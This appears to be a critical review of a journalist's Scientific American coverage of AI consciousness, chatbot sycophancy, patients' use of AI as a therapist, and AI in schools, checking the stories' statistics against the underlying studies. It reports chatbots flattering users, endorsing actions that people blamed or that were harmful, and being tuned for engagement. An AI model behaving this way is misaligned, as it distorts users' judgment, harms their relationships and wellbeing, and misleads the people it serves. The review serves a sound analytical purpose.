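Parshall writes in the feature that even most AI enthusiasts will say an LLM only predicts the next word and doesn't "know" anything. Parshall names none who hold this view, and the description was out of date by 2026.

It fits the first stage of training, in which an LLM learns from existing text. Developers then train it further on its own answers. People or other programs rate those answers, or automatic checks test whether a calculation is right or software runs, and developers adjust the model to make successful answers more likely. The model still produces text one piece at a time, but its word choices now depend partly on what leads to a good result, and not only on what a human writer would probably have written.

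LLMs can now write complex software and solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. It is hard to see how a system could do this without knowing anything, if knowing means having information and being able to use it. If knowing requires experience, then anyone who claims that LLMs know nothing is just assuming that they aren't conscious.

None of this makes them conscious. GNWT and IIT both concern what happens inside a system, so two systems could give identical answers but differ in whether they experience anything. AI researchers seem to accept this distinction between ability and experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked them which human-level abilities would require an AI system to have subjective experience, and no ability on the list got a majority. Most members of the public, however, thought that an AI therapist,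 judge or author of complex books would need it.

Predicting words doesn't rule out consciousness. Parshall's feature describes theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and conscious perception is its best guess. If those theories are right, a system that makes predictions can also be conscious. Whether it is conscious depends on what else it does, which the phrase "predicts the next word" leaves out.

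### What AI researchers expect

Parshall also told Pierre-Louis that "most AI people don't think that AI is anywhere close to consciousness." The May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which included 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, supports this for present systems. Asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, the researchers gave a median answer of 1 percent. The average was about 12 percent because a minority gave much larger figures.

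"Anywhere close" is harder to defend. The median estimate of the chance of conscious AI rose to 25 percent for 2034, and someone who sees that much chance within ten years doesn't think it is clearly far off. A quarter of those who answered put the chance by 2034 at 60 percent or more, and the median for 2100 rose to 70 percent.

Only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so the respondents may not be typical. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, so people are unlikely to have joined because of strong views on consciousness. Their answers are also more than two years old and don't account for newer models.

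Other surveys have asked people who know more about the mind. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, two years before ChatGPT was released, about 3 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that current AI systems were conscious and 82 percent rejected or leaned against it, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). In a more recent survey of 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting, cited in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, the median estimate of the chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030 was 20 percent.

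## Reporting on how chatbots affect their users

Parshall's two 2026 stories on chatbots both deal with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. In March, Parshall reported on experiments testing how flattering advice affects people who have fallen out with someone, and in June on a survey of psychologists whose patients take their problems to AI. Parshall has also written about how students describe ChatGPT and about schools that are restricting screens and AI.

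### The sycophancy study

In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Parshall covers research that *Science* published the same day. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on three sets of prompts. The first contained about 3,000 general requests for advice that people had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third contained more than 6,000 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

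One of Parshall's examples is a Reddit user who left trash in a park that had no bins. Human readers blamed the poster, saying visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sided with the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Parshall reports that the models were 49 percent more likely than humans to affirm the user overall, and 48 percent more likely on the general advice questions. They sided with 51 percent of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47 percent of the problematic actions. All four numbers match the paper, but they measure different things, and the wording of both the paper and her story obscures this.

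### What the percentages mean

Humans endorsed the user in 39 percent of the answers that took a clear position on the general advice questions. A relative increase of 49 percent would bring that rate to about 58 percent, but the models' rate was about 87 percent, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The "48 percent" is therefore the gap between 39 and 87, in percentage points. The models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did, so readers of the story will probably think the difference is smaller than it was. The overall figure of 49 is probably an average of 48, 51 and 47, which would mean that it isn't a relative increase either.

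The 51 percent is the share of cases in which the models sided with the poster. It can't be a relative increase over the human rate, which was zero because the researchers picked posts in which humans had blamed the poster. A model answering at random would also have sided with about half of these posters. The result shows that the models often excuse people whom other people blame, but it doesn't show how well they distinguish those people from posters who did nothing wrong.

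Parshall writes that the models "implicitly or explicitly" endorsed these posters. In the 2025 version, the researchers made the models give only a verdict, so every endorsement was explicit. When they let the models reply freely, the rate was 56 percent.

Parshall writes that the models endorsed 47 percent of the problematic actions, but Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. They left out neutral replies and those that helped without comment, because human raters couldn't reliably tell the two apart. This excluded between 64 and 92 percent of replies, depending on the model. If every reply is counted, the models openly endorsed only about 10 percent of the problematic statements. On the general advice questions, the same recalculation gives about 25 percent for the models and 12 percent for humans, which still supports the finding that models endorse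 people about twice as often as humans do.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, were already old when the story appeared, so the figures may not describe the chatbots people use now.

### How flattery affected people

Parshall correctly describes the paper's two types of experiment on people, which had 2,405 participants in total. In the first type, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

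People who got flattering replies felt more in the right, were less willing to apologize or change their behavior, and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Parshall calls the results "striking" but doesn't give the size of any effect. Flattery had the most influence in the imagined conflicts, where it reduced people's willingness to make amends by 28 percent in one version and 21 percent in another. In people's own conflicts, it reduced that willingness by 10 percent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who got flattering replies about their own conflicts also rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and 13 percent more likely to use the chatbot again.

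The researchers asked people what they intended to do, so nobody knows how many later apologized. The closest they came to measuring behavior was looking at messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In those messages, about 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattery.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Parshall writes that people preferred the flattering models to ones that "gave it to them straight". But in the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done, so it wasn't giving straight advice. Flattery may have made people more stubborn, but criticism may also have made them more apologetic, and the experiment can't separate the two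 effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

A team that includes Cheng later asked 1,099 people to discuss a conflict with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). After one conversation, the flattered group was no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at considering that person's point of view. This suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologize.

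### Longer use and changes in wording

Parshall points out that the study covered only brief interactions and quotes Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model. Calacci's research mostly supports this. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and compared the advice that models gave with and without that history. A stored profile of the user increased sycophancy by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1.

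The other limit in the story concerns wording. Parshall writes that LLMs are very sensitive to "surface-level changes" in a question and cites *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote 2,939 Reddit dilemmas and found that surface edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered the verdict only 7.5 percent of the time, about as often as a model contradicts itself when asked the same question twice. But retelling a dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts.

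Calacci concluded from this fragility that the *Science* results are "a bit of a floor" for how sycophantic the models can be. That doesn't follow, because a change of wording can also make a model harsher. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator defended their own behavior, the models often blamed the narrator more.

Parshall quotes three other outside researchers, who are also worried. Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who wrote a commentary to accompany the paper, argues that people learn from the "social friction" of hearing advice they don't like. Katherine Atwell of Northeastern University sees a risk that people will turn to chatbots instead of other people. None of the four outside researchers questions the study's design.

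A three-week experiment with 1,364 people, also by Ibrahim and colleagues, now provides some evidence on Atwell's worry. By the end, those who used a flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others.

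The best evidence on the other side is about decisions rather than quarrels. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices, such as how to invest or share money, and asked which way they were leaning. Only some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, apparently because it also raised points they had missed. A more flattering version had a weaker effect, but it still didn't push people further toward their first choice than no chat at all. People may react differently when they want to be right about a fight with a sister than when they are dividing up an investment, so both sets of results can be true.

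### Chatbots as a second therapist

Parshall's June story for Scientific American, *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, covers an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists. Of those surveyed, 77 percent had patients who used AI, and 35 percent had patients who used it as an extra therapist.

These figures are shares of psychologists. A psychologist with one such patient counts the same as one with 20, so the survey doesn't show that a third of patients use AI this way. Parshall points out that the survey is also limited to people already in therapy. For the wider public, Parshall cites a George Mason University survey in which 54 percent of people reported using AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs.

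Parshall doesn't mention the survey's response rate. The American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and got 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3 percent, according to its *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Psychologists with strong views on chatbots may have been more likely to answer.

Parshall reports that more than a third of the surveyed psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship saw some dependency, and that 15 percent reported delusional thinking. The American Psychological Association describes the second finding more broadly, as "distorted thinking or delusions". Some of these patients may have had such thoughts before they used a chatbot, and a survey of their psychologists can't establish what effect the chatbots had.

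Parshall leaves out positive findings from the same press release. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68 percent had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41 percent had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. Of all the psychologists, 54 percent were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, although 93 percent had concerns about certain patients. Feeling validated could be a sign of sycophancy, but the figure for coping skills is harder to explain that way, and including it would have given readers a more balanced account.

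### Friction and engagement

The story's central argument is that a good therapist sometimes disagrees with a patient, while a company that sells a chatbot has reasons to keep its users happy. Mitch Prinstein, a senior science adviser to the APA, told Parshall, "Therapy naturally involves gentle friction." Someone who believes that all their friends secretly dislike them needs a therapist to question that belief, and a chatbot may strengthen it by accepting it. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health, said that optimizing a product for engagement is different from optimizing it for patient care.

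The commercial part of the argument has some support. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But people may want only so much flattery, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

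Prinstein's stronger claim, that AI is "destined" not to provide what therapy needs, goes too far. Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams each got a chatbot to challenge its users just by changing its instructions. Developers choose to make chatbots agreeable, and they could choose differently for a product meant to treat people.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Some researchers have built such products, but Parshall doesn't discuss any trials of them. The best known is Therabot, from Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of it in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The comparison group was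 on a waiting list (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025), so the trial shows that Therabot is better than waiting. That matters to people who can't get an appointment, but the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

In a 2026 trial, university students in distress had less anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and that was indirectly linked to improvement. Prinstein had warned Parshall about the "false intimacy" that chatbots create, but in this trial the feeling of closeness may have contributed to the improvement.

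Other results are weaker. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot, and found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety. The study was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, summarizes another negative result from a trial of women around the time of pregnancy.

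*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. The combined results showed a small to moderate improvement in depression across ten studies, but essentially no effect on anxiety across eight.

Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, told Parshall that AI might eventually provide safe support but that nothing on the market did yet. The trials don't contradict him, because a good result for one specialized chatbot is weak evidence about the general ones most people use. The Therabot researchers warned that developers don't train or evaluate companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms. Still, by mentioning the trials, Parshall would have shown readers that researchers are already testing the kind of tool Evans described.

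Parshall quotes no AI company in the June story. For the March story, OpenAI didn't respond to their request for comment and Google declined to comment on Gemini. Parshall instead cites a 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that some versions of GPT-4o had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and promised more guardrails.

### Students and schools

Parshall's 2025 Scientific American story *Is ChatGPT a Drug?* is about how people think about AI rather than what it does to them. Researchers asked international postgraduates in the UK to describe AI's role in their academic writing with a metaphor, and collected 277 metaphors. One student compared AI to high heels, saying it made the writing look elegant but sometimes caused a fall.

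The researchers sorted the metaphors into four groups. Some students used AI for technical help such as grammar, and called it makeup or a measuring tape. Others used it to develop a text and compared it to a compass. A third group felt it transformed their work, and eight people called it a mind reader because it put hard ideas into words for them. "Drug" was the most common metaphor only in the fourth group, on hazards, so the headline reflects one of the darker answers. All the students already used ChatGPT-4, which required a paid subscription at the time, and people who had rejected AI might have chosen harsher comparisons.

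Emily Weinstein, a technology researcher at Harvard University, told Parshall that a single metaphor can hide both benefits and dangers. If people think of social media as crack cocaine, she said, it becomes hard to discuss moderate use.

In *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating*, published in Scientific American in late summer 2026, Parshall describes schools trying to set such limits. New York City had frozen teachers' access to educational software while officials, under public pressure for a two-year moratorium, decided how to allow AI in classrooms. Utah had banned most classroom screens up to third grade. But 74 percent of teachers and school leaders in one survey said their schools had not cut spending on educational technology in response to parents' objections and had no plans to.

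Parshall describes the research as "highly nuanced". Programs that only drill students don't promote learning, while interactive ones that give immediate feedback show benefits. Schools that locked phones in pouches had more disciplinary incidents and lower student well-being in the first year. Both then improved, but locking up phones had no meaningful effect on test scores. None of this research directly tests AI. Parshall's evidence on AI comes mostly from surveys and interviews, including a College Board finding that 84 percent of high school students use it for schoolwork. One student reportedly films himself doing homework in case someone accuses him of cheating.

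### Who proposes the remedies

Most of the remedies in these stories come from Parshall's sources. She reports that Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring companies to test models for sycophancy before release, but she doesn't say whether this would work. A model can score well on such a test by rarely changing its answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that gave in less to users also tended to change their answers less when a reliable source corrected them. An audit would therefore need to measure both how often a model gives in to users and how often it accepts reliable corrections.

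Simply labeling advice as AI-generated looks less promising. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from AI, but flattery influenced them just as much.

The APA has launched a "digital badge" that rates mental health tools on their scientific backing and privacy protections. In a published guide, it also advises people to ask chatbots for "evidence-based" answers, watch for assumptions in their own questions and check what they learn with a professional. The last suggestion is sensible, though the psychologists the APA represents have a professional interest in it. Parshall repeats the guide's suggestions without criticism and ends with Prinstein's comments, which comes close to recommending them.

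Parshall's sources on schools favor support rather than bans alone. Larz May, who runs a nonprofit on teenagers and technology, called bans "just a starting line", and Silvia Noguerón-Liu of the University of Colorado Boulder said teachers' knowledge and actions matter most. Axios' *Classrooms lean into analog learning in the AI era* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Teachers has proposed limits on both AI and screens.

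In the metaphors story, Parshall comes closest to endorsing a remedy. Building on Weinstein's comments, they write in their own voice that finding better language for AI "will require more listening and classroom discussion", perhaps for each assignment. Teachers might then allow AI for brainstorming on one essay and rule it out on the next.
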